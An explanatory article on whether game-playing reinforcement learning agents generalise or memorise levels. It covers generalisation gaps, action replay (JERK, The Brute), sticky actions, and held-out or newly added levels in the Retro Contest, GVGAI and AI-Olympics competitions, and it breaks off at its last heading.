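# Unseen maps and shuffled task order as tests of whether game-playing agents generalise or memorise

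## What is the difference between memorising a game and learning to play it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation (often just the picture on the screen), chooses an action such as "left" or "jump", and sometimes collects a reward, a number that the task's designers assign for doing well. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Play is divided into episodes, each of which starts from a freshly reset game and ends when the agent wins, loses or runs out of time. The total reward in an episode is called the return, or score.

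Many games are divided into levels. A level (some papers write "map" or "layout") is one arrangement of walls, objects and goals, and the game's rules stay the same from level to level. An agent that practises for millions of steps on the same few levels can end up with a high score on them for two reasons. It may have learned to play the game, in which case it will also cope with levels it has never met. Or it may have memorised what works on the practice levels, in which case it will do badly on new ones.

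Testing an agent on its training levels is therefore like setting an exam from the practice questions, where students who understand the subject do well and so do those who have memorised the answers. Researchers nevertheless reported results this way for years. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that research in the field tends to "train on the test set". Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* about two widely used test beds, Atari games and the MuJoCo physics simulator.

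Competitions have tried several ways to stop agents from relying on memorisation. Some test agents on hidden levels. The AI-Olympics was a series of online contests in simulated sports that ran from 2021 to 2023. Wang, Song and colleagues report in *AI-Olympics* (2024) that the organisers added new maps in each round of a maze race, and in other contests shuffled the order in which agents played several sports. Each of these measures prevents some kinds of memorising but not others.

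### Training levels and held-out levels

The survey by Kirk and colleagues sets out a formal framework that later work has kept using. Reinforcement learning normally treats a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward for each change, and a distribution of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of such tasks, one for each value of a context *c*. The context can be a seed (the number from which a program generates a particular level), a level's ID, or a list of parameters. The environment draws *c* at the start of an episode and keeps it until the episode ends (*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, 2024). In a maze game, each *c* is one maze. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), *c* is a physical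 property such as gravity or friction, which the agent never observes directly.

The experimenter then picks two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing, with no member in common. Let R(π, c) stand for the average return of policy π in context c. The generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{train}}[R(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{test}}[R(\pi, c)]$$

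The generalisation gap is an agent's average score on the training levels minus its average score on held-out levels, which it never trained on. Some benchmarks don't fully separate the two sets. Procgen is a suite of 16 arcade games in which a program generates each level from a seed. Under its standard protocol, agents train on 200 seeds and are then tested on levels from the full range of seeds, including those 200. The overlap hardly matters because the program can generate so many levels.

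In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small grid mazes, where the best possible score on any maze was 2.1. Agents trained on ten mazes of the simplest kind scored the full 2.1 on those ten but averaged about −0.1 on held-out mazes from the same generator, a gap of 2.2. An untrained agent that moves at random can also expect a score below zero, because running out of time costs a point. With thousands of training mazes, the gap nearly closed.

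A small gap between training and test scores doesn't always mean that an agent has generalised. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that plays at random everywhere has a gap of zero. The gap can also look small because the test levels happen to be easier, and if the training and test levels are the same, it is zero whatever the agent has learned. For any specific problem, Kirk and colleagues would rather see the score on held-out levels as the main result, with the gap alongside it.

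Tests also differ in how much practice they allow. In a zero-shot test, the agent's network gets no further training on the test level, but the agent may still adapt within an episode, for instance by remembering which dead ends it has tried. In a few-shot test, the agent may practise on the test level for a limited time, which greatly affects what the score means.

Tests also differ in where their levels come from. If a program generates five-by-five mazes, and an agent trains on some and is tested on others, the test is within-distribution because the same rules produced both sets. Testing the agent on nine-by-nine mazes, or on mazes with a type of wall not seen in training, is out-of-distribution. A well-known example of this harder test comes from robotics, where engineers train a policy in simulation and then run it on a real robot.

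### Four ways to score without general skill

A very small T-shaped maze is enough to distinguish the kinds of memorising. Suppose the agent starts at the foot of the stem, three squares below the junction. The goal is two squares to the right of the junction, and the left arm is a dead end. The solution is up, up, up, right, right.

An agent can store those five moves and play them back without using what is on the screen. This is action replay, which researchers also call an open-loop policy. A closed-loop policy, by contrast, keeps checking the state of the game. Replay works every time as long as the game restarts in the same way and behaves exactly as it did before. It fails if the goal is in the left arm or the agent starts one square lower.

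Layout memorisation does use the screen, but only to recognise a known level and recall what worked there. Picture an agent that has trained on ten mazes, of which the T is one. It recognises the T and has a good move ready for every square in it. If something knocks it off course it simply makes the move that belongs to the square where it now stands. An eleventh maze defeats it. (A neural network keeps no numbered list of mazes, of course. It computes moves from pictures, and the computation happens to come out right on ten of them.)

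Ordinary learning agents can memorise a surprising number of mazes. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, in a way that depended only on the level, so the same kind of object could be worth collecting in one maze and avoiding in another. No general rule about objects can work here, so an agent has to identify which maze it is in. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still averaged 2.0 out of a possible 2.1 on them, but about −0.1 on held-out mazes.

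The other shortcuts arise only where an agent must play several games. If the T-maze always comes first, wrestling second and curling third, an agent with three separate policies can switch between them by counting events, without identifying the current game. Following a memorised order is a higher-level form of action replay, in which the stored sequence consists of policies instead of moves. If the organisers shuffle the events, the agent may use its curling policy in the maze.

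An agent can still recognise each task when the order is shuffled. It identifies the maze game, for example, by some telltale feature on the screen and switches to the policy made for mazes. Wang and colleagues shuffled the events in their contests so that agents would have to identify the current one, and they observed that many agents still applied a targeted policy to each. Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable, since people also know which sport they are playing and adjust accordingly. The limitation appears when the agent meets a new game for which it has no policy. Recognising the maze game is also different from being good at mazes, since the maze policy could itself be a stored list of moves.

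A policy with general skill at the maze game would perform about as well in a new maze as in one it had seen before. It would locate the goal and the walls in its way, and in a mirror image of the T it would turn left because the goal is on the left. If it could see only its immediate surroundings, it would explore and avoid going down the same dead end twice.

There is no sharp line in practice between memorising a game and learning to play it. An agent that recognises whole mazes is memorising layouts, but one that recognises single corners and junctions, and recalls what worked at each, has partly learned to navigate, because new mazes consist largely of familiar corners. Memorising can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues compare it to muscle memory, which lets people act quickly without attending to every detail but breaks down when something small changes. Their example is a bicycle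 whose front wheel turns left when the rider steers right; relearning to ride it can take months. They describe noticing that a routine has failed, and then adapting or relearning it, as a key human ability.

### JERK, an agent that never looks at the screen

The clearest example of how far action replay can go is JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), a short script that Nichol and colleagues wrote as a baseline for a benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog video games. JERK has no neural network and ignores the screen. It uses only the rewards, which in this benchmark grow as Sonic moves to the right.

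The JERK script alternates between exploring and replaying. When it explores, it holds "right" for 100 time steps, a little under seven seconds, with occasional jumps. If the reward has not gone up, it moves back to the left for 70 steps, jumping as it goes, and tries again. At the end of the episode, it stores the sequence of actions up to the point where total reward peaked. When it replays, it runs the stored sequence with the best average reward. The chance of replaying starts at 25% and rises as practice time runs down, reaching 100% for the last quarter of the session.

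Each algorithm had a million time steps on each of 11 test levels, about 18 hours of game time per level. The score counts every episode in that period, including poor early attempts, and finishing a level earns between 9,000 and 10,000. JERK averaged 1,904. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm that, unlike JERK, uses the screen image as input, averaged 1,489 when it started from scratch on the same levels. JERK scored higher than PPO on 7 of the 11 levels.

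JERK beat PPO but not Rainbow, another learning algorithm, which reached 2,749 from scratch, and it fell far short of the human average of 7,438. Nichol and colleagues attribute its lead over PPO to perfect memory and a tailored way of exploring. A person who knew the game gave JERK the rule "run right and jump", which is sensible in Sonic. The result still shows that an agent can score in the same range as a learning algorithm without using any information about what is in front of it.

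Keeping the 11 test levels out of the benchmark's training set made no difference to JERK, because it never used the training set. It memorised the test levels during the practice time that a few-shot test allows. In a zero-shot test it would have had nothing to replay. Nichol and colleagues listed this among the possible weaknesses of their benchmark, because mastering a Sonic level takes some memorising, and algorithms that are good at memorising quickly may not be good at much else.

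### The Brute and sticky actions

An earlier program for playing Atari games was similar to JERK. The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform on which agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games, was originally deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. The console had no source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that programmers got round this by advancing a number generator on every frame, including the title screen, so that the player's delay in pressing start randomised the game. A computer agent with perfect timing removes this source of variation too.

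The Brute exploits this determinism. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it briefly in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2015), and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues described it in full in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). The program keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has played, starting from the beginning of the episode. In a deterministic game, one visit to a branch shows exactly what it yields. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best line so far, follows it, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. Under the 2015 paper's evaluation protocol, it beat the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

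Machado and colleagues wanted to change the platform in a way that would expose such programs without affecting other agents. They used sticky actions, which means that at each time step the game has a fixed probability, set at 0.25, of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. They tested The Brute and DQN, the neural-network algorithm that had made Atari a famous test bed, on five games with and without sticky actions.

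| Game | The Brute, deterministic | The Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score on every game, including the two where it had been well ahead, while DQN's score barely changed. The T-maze shows why. The agent sends up, up, up, right, right, but the game repeats "up" in place of the first "right". The agent bumps into the wall at the junction, then moves right once, and the stored sequence ends one square short of the goal. A policy that responds to the screen presses "right" again. Over the thousands of steps in an Atari game, these errors accumulate, and The Brute soon reaches a history it has rarely or never seen.

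Milder kinds of randomness are less effective. One popular method was to begin each episode with a random number of idle steps, but everything after that is deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that programs like The Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones does stop replay, but it also hurts agents that have learned to play. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can send the agent over the edge. Hausknecht and Stone had already compared these options on 61 games, using one agent that had memorised action sequences and another that had trained with some randomness. Randomly repeating the last action hurt the memorising agent badly but barely affected the other. Sticky actions have since become common, and the research software presented in *Dopamine* (2018) uses them by default.

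Random variation in action timing makes replay less effective but doesn't prevent it. In the Sonic benchmark, each action started one frame late with probability 0.25, and JERK still scored 1,904 points. Because JERK keeps a running average for each stored sequence, it favours sequences that still work when the timing is slightly off. Sonic also rewards partial success, so a run that ends in a pit halfway through the level still earns the reward for half the distance.

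Sticky actions neither detect nor prevent layout memorisation. A late action moves the agent to a neighbouring square of a maze that it still recognises, and it has also learned a move for that square. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on the training mazes that the agents had memorised, adding sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. The scores stayed high, although the same agents did badly on held-out mazes. At every level of stickiness, agents trained on ten mazes looked almost the same as agents trained on 10,000. Training with sticky actions did not prevent memorisation either, since agents still learned mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. So DQN's steady scores in the table are good evidence that it responds to what is on the screen, but they don't show whether it could handle a level of Asterix that it had never played.

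Hausknecht and Stone suggested that the best source of randomness might be a second player. In the AI-Olympics games, two agents share a map and can block and shove each other, so replaying a fixed sequence of actions is unlikely to work even on a familiar map. But a shove disrupts an agent in much the same way as a late action, and an agent that has memorised the map can recover from it. Detecting this kind of memorisation requires a map the agent has not seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping training and test levels separate even in games that already include randomness.

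## What happens when agents meet hand-made levels they have never seen?

Two contests, launched in 2017 and 2018, tested agents on levels that people had built by hand and kept out of the training set. OpenAI's Retro Contest, which used the Sonic games, gave each agent about 18 hours of play to adapt to a hidden level. The best agent earned a little under half of the available points. The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) Learning Competition used simpler games and, from its second year, gave agents no practice time on the hidden levels. Most GVGAI entries ranked below a program that chose its actions at random.

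### The Sonic benchmark

Nichol and colleagues built their benchmark from three Sonic the Hedgehog games with nearly the same rules and controls. Each game is divided into zones, and most zones have several acts, which tend to share scenery and objects but differ in layout. The benchmark treats each act as a level, for a total of 58. To pick the test levels, the researchers drew zones at random from those with more than one act, then drew one act from each. That gave 11 held-out levels and left 47 for training. An agent tested on Act 2 of Green Hill Zone, for example, may already have trained on Acts 1 and 3, so little is new to it except the arrangement of the platforms and obstacles.

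An agent is not allowed to carry anything over from one test level to the next. Nichol and colleagues limited practice to a million time steps per level to make the test easier than zero-shot but harder than one with unlimited practice. With unlimited practice, an agent could learn each test level from scratch, and its earlier training would hardly matter.

The human average of 7,438 points comes from four people who practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour.

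Nichol and colleagues tested how much earlier experience helps an agent by training a single network on all 47 training levels at once, then training it further on each test level separately. They called this joint training and tried it with both PPO and Rainbow.

| Agent | Average over the million steps | Score at the end of practice |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| PPO, joint training | 3,128 | 3,926 |
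| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, joint training | 2,969 | 3,704 |

Joint training doubled PPO's score but helped Rainbow much less. By the end of practice, Rainbow performed equally well with or without joint training. What it had learned from the 47 training levels gave it a slightly better start, which raised its average score over the whole practice period but didn't improve its final performance.

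The benefit of joint training also varied a lot between levels. On Act 2 of Green Hill Zone, PPO averaged 8,769 points with joint training, compared with 2,478 from scratch and 8,166 for the human players. On Act 3 of Star Light Zone, PPO did worse with joint training (1,445 points) than from scratch (2,134). Yet the jointly trained network had scored 6,364 and 8,336 on the zone's first two acts, which were in its training set.

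Joint training took hundreds of millions of time steps. Scores rose on both the training and test levels for roughly the first 50 million steps, then only on the training levels. The network's zero-shot score on the test levels barely rose after the first few million steps. Most of what the network learned in advance was therefore either specific to the training levels or useful only as a starting point for more learning.

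### The Retro Contest and its two test sets

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* opened in April 2018 and ran for two months. Entrants could train on any levels or data, including the benchmark's published test levels, so OpenAI needed new levels for the test. One entrant, competing as "aborg", added training levels from Sonic games for two other consoles.

The contest used two sets of hidden levels. During the two months, a public leaderboard ranked submissions on five rough levels that OpenAI had made in a level editor. OpenAI reported that 229 teams submitted solutions, averaging about 20 each. After every submission, a team saw its score and a video of its agent playing.

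This feedback allows another kind of overfitting. An agent starts afresh each time it plays a leaderboard level, but its programmers remember the last result. If they keep only the changes that raise the score, they gradually fit their program to those five levels, even though the agent has never trained on them in advance. For the final, OpenAI therefore tested the latest submission from each of the top ten entrants on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. Each agent played each level three times with different seeds.

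The ranking changed only slightly in the final, which is some evidence that the leading teams hadn't relied heavily on quirks of the five leaderboard levels. The evidence is limited, because if all ten teams had overfitted to the same degree, their scores would have dropped but their order would have stayed the same.

| Entry | Algorithm | Trained on other levels first? | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
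| Dharmaraja | PPO | Yes | 4,692 |
| mistake | Rainbow | No | 4,446 |
| aborg | PPO | Yes | 4,430 |
| OpenAI baseline | PPO | Yes | 4,070 |
| OpenAI baseline | Rainbow | Yes | 3,843 |
| OpenAI baseline | Rainbow | No | 3,498 |

The winning team, Dharmaraja, beat OpenAI's joint PPO baseline by 622 points. Its agent used colour images instead of greyscale, could choose from more button combinations, and received an extra reward for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. The team also tried some ideas specific to Sonic, but they didn't help.

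The runner-up, mistake, shows how much the practice allowance affects the score. Its agent began each test level with an untrained network. The team had added a layer to the Rainbow network and retuned some of its settings, such as how many steps of reward it adds up before estimating the rest. They had also tried joint training, but it made their agent worse. On the final levels, mistake's agent started with far lower scores than Dharmaraja's and aborg's, and it reached a 12-hour time limit before using all its practice. It still finished second, 246 points behind the winner.

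An agent can therefore do well in this contest by learning each new level quickly, by bringing skill from earlier levels, or both, and the final score doesn't show which. The learning curves partly do, because an agent's first few episodes on a level mostly reflect what it already knew. The practice time also lets an agent memorise the hidden level, as JERK did on the benchmark.

OpenAI was more optimistic. Because the winning solutions were general learning methods rather than tricks designed for the contest, it concluded that entrants can't cheat their way through the problem. The results support this for Sonic-specific tricks, but a general learning method can still memorise a level.

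### The GVGAI Learning Competition

GVGAI is a collection of more than a hundred small two-dimensional arcade games. A short text file defines the rules of each game, and another lays out each level, with text characters standing for walls, monsters and other objects, so new levels are very easy to make. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, explain that the organisers began running contests in 2014 because entrants in single-game competitions kept adding engineering that worked for only one game. In the original contests, agents could use a forward model, a copy of the game for trying out moves before making them. The Learning Competition, which started in 2017, removed the forward model, so agents had to learn by playing.

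The first edition used ten games, each with three levels for learning and two hidden levels. Agents had five minutes to learn each game. Liu reports in *Learning in GVGAI* that one of the four entries beat the random player, by 184 points to 178. It used simple Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. This agent had ranked last of six on the training set, while the agent that ranked first there finished fifth in the test.

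In 2018 the organisers switched to three games, each with two public levels and three hidden ones. Entrants received the public levels a month before the deadline and could train on them with unlimited computing power. Only two entries arrived, both from the same group. The organisers also ran some sample agents, including DQN. On one hidden level of a shooting game, DQN scored 61.5, compared with 41.7 for a strong agent that had access to the forward model. On the other two hidden levels, DQN scored −1 and 0.3, compared with 48.6 and 3.1. Liu attributes DQN's one good result to that level being very similar to a training level, which would make it a weak test of generalisation.

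Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) report the competition's 2019 and 2020 results in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, which they later revised to cover all five years. The two 2019 events were at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) and the Conference on Games (CoG).

| Event | Entry | Points | Wins out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC 2019 | mballa | 174 | 10 |
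| | Random player | 158 | 1 |
| | Ben | 151 | 14 |
| CoG 2019 | Random player | 158 | 9 |
| | mballa | 153 | 20 |
| | TNTBot | 124 | 1 |
| | UjiAgent | 120 | 0 |
| 2020 | Xybb | 189 | 10 |
| | Random player | 149 | 4 |
| | Visionpack2 | 129 | 2 |
| | Elianentity | 109 | 0 |
| | Visionpack3 | 102 | 1 |
| | Visionpack | 101 | 2 |

The random player won one of the 2019 events and came second in the other. In 2020 it beat every entry except Xybb, which Hu and colleagues had built with their own method. Nobody entered in 2021.

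### How a random player came first

At CoG 2019, mballa won more than twice as many games as the random player but still finished behind it. According to Hu and colleagues, each entry plays each hidden level ten times, and the organisers rank the entries on each level by average score, then number of wins, then game length. The top five entries on a level receive 25, 18, 15, 12 and 10 points, and the entry with the most points over all the levels wins the contest.

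Two parts of this system can lower the rank of an agent with many wins. First, score comes before wins, so an agent that scores highly and then loses can rank above one that wins with a low score. Second, the organisers award points separately for each level, so an entry that wins all ten games on two levels but ranks low on the other seven will have 20 wins and a mediocre total. The published tables give only totals, so they don't show how much each part contributed to mballa's defeat.

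Other accounts of the competition put wins ahead of score, including Perez-Liebana and colleagues' description of the rules and *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020). The choice can change which agent ranks higher. Balla and colleagues trained several agents on Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. On one held-out level, one agent averaged 1,561 points and won 47% of its games, while another averaged 348 points and won 70%.

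Hu and colleagues count wins out of 180, but three games with three hidden levels each and ten runs per level make only 90 runs, and they don't explain the difference. This doesn't affect the comparison between entries, since the same total applies to all of them. No entry played these hidden levels well under either ranking rule. Even mballa's 20 wins at CoG 2019 are only 11% of 180, compared with 5% for the random player.

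### Edited levels

Hu and colleagues blame the poor results up to 2019 partly on the levels. Some hidden levels were a different size from the training levels, which changed the size of the screen image, and many neural networks accept only one image size. According to Balla and colleagues, the winning entry at CEC 2019 dealt with this by averaging each visual feature over the whole screen. Averaging lets an agent handle images of any size but discards information about where things are. The hidden levels also looked very different from the training levels, because the organisers had designed the two sets separately. Hu and colleagues are not surprised that an agent acts more or less at random in a situation unlike any it has trained on.

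For 2020 the organisers changed both things. All the levels of a game now had the same screen size, and a human designer made the hidden levels by editing the training levels. There were three new games. In GoldDigger, the player collects jewels and avoids or kills monsters. In TreasureKeeper, the player pushes boxes around to keep monsters away from treasure chests. In WaterPuzzle, the player has to find a key in a maze and take it to a door. Each game had one hidden level of each of the following kinds:

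- **One tile changed.** In GoldDigger, the designer replaced a single obstacle in a corner with a jewel. An agent that has memorised the original level can pass this test as long as it still recognises the level, so a pass is weak evidence of general skill. A failure is more informative, because it suggests that the agent depends on small details of the picture.
- **Several tiles changed.** In GoldDigger, the designer changed most of the middle row, which put new obstacles in the way. Moves that an agent has memorised for that part of the level may now be wrong, so it has to find another way round.
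- **Two halves joined.** The top half of one training level sits above the bottom half of the other. The organisers wanted to check whether agents had retained what they learned on both levels. An agent that decides which level it is in, and then uses the moves for that level, will go wrong in one of the halves. An agent that has memorised smaller areas can still do well.

The designer also moved the player's starting position in every hidden level. This prevents an agent from succeeding by simply replaying earlier actions, but it makes failures harder to interpret. If an agent fails on a level with one changed tile, the cause may be the new starting position rather than the tile.

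After the redesign, all four entries other than Xybb still finished below the random player, so differences in size and appearance can't have been the only problem. But the entries are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve, because two of them had trained only on GoldDigger and played at random in the other two games, and a third played TreasureKeeper at random.

### An agent with two views of the screen

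Hu and colleagues suspected that the agents' input was also to blame. Most entries used a picture of the whole screen, which changes from level to level. But the area immediately around the player often looks familiar, since there are only so many ways to arrange a wall, a monster and a jewel. They therefore designed an agent with two inputs. One is the whole level, shifted so that the player is always in the centre, and the other is the five-by-five block of tiles around the player. The agent also replaces each tile's pixels with a code for its contents, such as a wall or a jewel, which greatly reduces the information the network has to process.

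Hu and colleagues tested which of these changes mattered by comparing agents with one or both views, and with pixels or tile codes, using DQN, PPO and another standard algorithm, A2C. On the hidden levels of GoldDigger and TreasureKeeper, the full design scored significantly higher than the reduced versions or about the same. With PPO, it scored higher than the version with one view and raw pixels on all three hidden GoldDigger levels, but neither version won a game on those levels.

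The first version of the paper includes scores on both the training levels and the hidden levels of GoldDigger. With only the whole-level view, DQN averaged 27 points on one training level and 29 on the copy with one changed tile. With both views, it averaged 68 and 69. There was no generalisation gap in either case, so the second view more than doubled both scores by making the agent better at the game.

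The same experiments suggest one way a trained agent can do worse than a random one. Hu and colleagues tested their DQN agent both when it always took its highest-rated action and when it chose with some randomness, favouring higher-rated actions. With both views, the agent averaged 133 points either way on a GoldDigger training level. On the copy with several changed tiles, it averaged 127 points with randomness but only 36 without it. Hu and colleagues explain that an agent without randomness can get stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into a wall. A random player doesn't have this problem. But in TreasureKeeper, where a single wrong step towards a monster can end the game, randomness tended to lower the score.

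WaterPuzzle produced much clearer evidence of memorising. PPO with the whole-level view and tile codes won all 20 of its games on each of the two training levels. It scored no points in 60 games on the three hidden levels, where the random player won 3 of its 60 games. An agent with access to the forward model won 50 of its 60 games on the hidden levels, so they were solvable.

Hu and colleagues then trained PPO again, this time putting the player in a new starting position at the beginning of each episode. With tile codes, PPO again won every game on the training levels and scored nothing on the hidden levels. These agents had practised from many starting positions, so they can't have been replaying one fixed sequence of moves. The results fit better with the agents having memorised the layouts. None of the learning agents that Hu and colleagues tested beat the level with one changed tile,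 with or without the second view.

The difference between the games may come from what each one requires. In GoldDigger, moving towards a nearby jewel is a good idea almost anywhere, so habits from the training levels still work after a level is edited. In WaterPuzzle, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the key, and a small change can make a memorised route useless.

In 2021, with no other entries, the organisers ran the PPO version of their agent, Arcane, on three new games. In TrappedHero it won all 20 games on one training level and scored nothing on the other four levels, one of which was also a training level. In BraveKeeper it won 12 of 20 games on a level made by joining halves of two training levels, but only 4 and 3 on the training levels themselves. The joined level was much easier, as a random player averaged 33.5 points on it and only 7 and 5 on the two originals, so Arcane's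 better result there is not evidence of excellent generalisation.

### Which two levels an agent trains on

The competition entries had often trained for a fairly short time, and some ignored whole games. Balla and colleagues ran a more thorough version of the same test. They trained three variants of A2C on four GVGAI games with five levels each, using one or two levels per game and training for 50 million frames. They then tested the agents on all five levels without further training, usually playing each level 60 times.

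The most regular pattern appeared in Missile Command, a game with no randomness in which the player shoots down missiles before they hit cities. Plain A2C won every game on the levels it had trained on and almost none on the others, apart from one level that is impossible to lose. When Balla and colleagues trained it on the first and second levels, it won every game on the second and none on the third. When they trained it on the first and third levels instead, it won every game on the third and none on the second.

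Balla and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorised a sequence of moves. This is plausible in a game without randomness, but the agents could instead have memorised the layouts, which would produce the same results. Sticky actions on the training levels could have helped to tell the two apart.

They also conclude that randomness in a game helps agents generalise, because agents did better in Aliens, a shooting game with random elements, than in Missile Command. After training on only the first level of Aliens, plain A2C won 70% of its games on the second level and 25% on the fifth, but none on the third or fourth. However, the two games differ in many other ways, and the first two levels of Aliens are much alike. Zhang and colleagues, who varied the randomness while keeping the game the same, found that agents memorised their training levels with or without it.

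Zelda, in which the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding monsters, also has randomness, but it didn't help agents win levels they hadn't seen. Agents that trained on the first and fifth levels won between 60% and 90% of their games on those two and none on the other three. The second level has three types of monster that move in different ways, and no agent that trained on the first and second levels learned to win consistently even on those two.

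In Seaquest, results depended heavily on the choice of training levels. Plain A2C trained on the first two levels won 70%, 15% and 10% of its games on the three held-out levels. When Balla and colleagues replaced the second level with the fourth, it won every game on all five levels. Divers appear five times as often on the fourth level, which makes it easier for an agent to discover that bringing four of them to the surface at once earns 1,000 points. Surfacing also refills the submarine's oxygen, and to win, a player only has to avoid running out of oxygen or touching a sea creature. The perfect result comes from two training runs, because they left out a third in which the agent failed to learn.

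An agent trained on only two levels may fail on hidden ones because those two levels never required the relevant skill. Balla and colleagues suggest that a few levels with the right features might work as well for training as many randomly generated ones.

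## What does adding new maps in every round test?

The Retro Contest and the GVGAI competition tested agents on levels that entrants could not practise on beforehand. The AI-Olympics organisers instead kept adding new maps to their maze race while the contest was running. A new map tests generalisation only in the round when it first appears, because entrants can train on it afterwards. An agent's overall score combines results from new and old maps, so it can rise from round to round even if the agent handles unfamiliar maps no better than before.

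### The AI-Olympics

Jidi, an online platform for evaluating game-playing agents, ran the eight AI-Olympics contests. It ran two of them jointly with the committee of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

| Contest | Game | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021 | Running | 145 |
| Spring 2022 | Curling | 103 |
| Summer 2022 | Four games in one match | 166 |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2022 | Four games in one match | 75 |
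| Fall 2022 | Wrestling | 103 |
| Winter 2022 | Table hockey | 89 |
| Spring 2023 | Billiards | 59 |
| IJCAI 2023 | Six games in one match | 58 |

All the games take place in a two-dimensional world with simulated physics. Wang and colleagues describe each agent as an elastic circle that moves by pushing itself forward and turning. Moving uses stored energy, and an agent that runs out loses control of its movement. The agent sees only a limited area around it. Walls, goal lines and other objects are simple shapes, and their colour shows what they do. Every game has two agents with the same abilities and opposite interests.

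Entrants upload their code, and Jidi runs the matches and updates a live ranking. It pairs agents using the Swiss system, in which nobody is knocked out and competitors usually meet others with a similar record so far. Entrants can also watch replays of other agents' matches.

### The Running game and its growing map pool

In the Running game, two agents race through a maze, and the first to reach a red dashed goal line wins. The black walls are sticky, so an agent that hits one loses speed. Agents can't see the whole maze, so one that already knows the layout has a big advantage. It can take the correct turn at every junction without exploring.

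The contest initially drew its matches from two maps. In later rounds the organisers added two more at a time and raised the chance of drawing the new ones. They built the new maps from the same kinds of elements as the old ones, so the test was roughly within-distribution. When a map first appears, an agent can't succeed by replaying old actions or recalling a memorised layout, though familiar corners can still help it.

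Each round adds new maps to the pool, so entrants have less chance to overfit than they had with the Retro Contest's five leaderboard levels. Wang and colleagues designed the series with this kind of problem in mind, because they consider most benchmark suites too static for agents that improve so quickly.

They report that agents moved better and finished more races on newly introduced maps as the contest went on. They attribute this to entrants adding the new maps to their training and using data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of existing examples. They conclude that this broader training helped the agents generalise.

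The finding could mean two things. Suppose the organisers add maps C and D in round two, and maps E and F in round three. Agents might do better on C and D in round three than they did in round two. Entrants would have had time to train on those maps, so memorising would be enough to produce the improvement. Or agents might do better on E and F in round three than they did on C and D in round two, which would be an improvement on maps they hadn't seen before. Wang and colleagues don't say which comparison they made, and their four-page paper gives no scores for individual maps or rounds. They explain the finding by saying that entrants trained on the new maps, which would account for an improvement on C and D without any generalisation.

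An improvement on maps that agents are playing for the first time would be better evidence, but it could still have several causes. Entrants changed their agents between rounds, and an agent that steers better or wastes less energy will be faster in any maze. Maps E and F might be easier than C and D. Weaker entrants might have dropped out, which would raise the average even if nobody improved.

Real generalisation is also possible, but the pool grows by only two maps per round. Unless data augmentation adds a lot of variety, that is far less training material than the thousands of mazes Zhang and colleagues used to nearly close the gap. The finding also comes from a single contest, the only one of the eight devoted to the Running game.

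### How a memorising agent's score can rise

An overall win rate is even harder to interpret than results on the new maps alone. Let *K* be an agent's win rate on maps it has trained on, *U* its win rate on new maps, and *p* the chance that a match uses a new map. Its expected overall win rate is

$$S = (1-p)K + pU$$

Suppose an agent that memorises maps wins 90% of its matches on known maps and 20% on new ones, and the organisers draw each new map twice as often as each old one. After every round, its programmers retrain it on that round's new maps, so those maps join the known ones.

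| Old maps | New maps | Chance of drawing a new map | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 43% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 6 | 2 | 40% | 62% |
| 8 | 2 | 33% | 67% |

The agent's overall win rate rises from 43% to 67% in four rounds, but it still wins only 20% of its matches on maps it hasn't seen. The overall rate rises because maps the agent has memorised make up a growing share of the pool.

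Drawing new maps more often slows this effect but doesn't stop it. If all maps were equally likely to be drawn, the memorising agent would score 55% with two old and two new maps, and 67% a round later. To stop the effect, the organisers would have to keep *p* constant. For example, to keep two thirds of matches on new maps while adding two maps per round, they would have to make each new map twice as likely as an old one when there are two old maps, four times as likely when there are four, and so on. The memorising agent would then stay at 43%. Wang and colleagues say that new maps were more likely to be drawn, but not by how much or whether this changed as the pool grew.

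### Scoring each agent at first exposure

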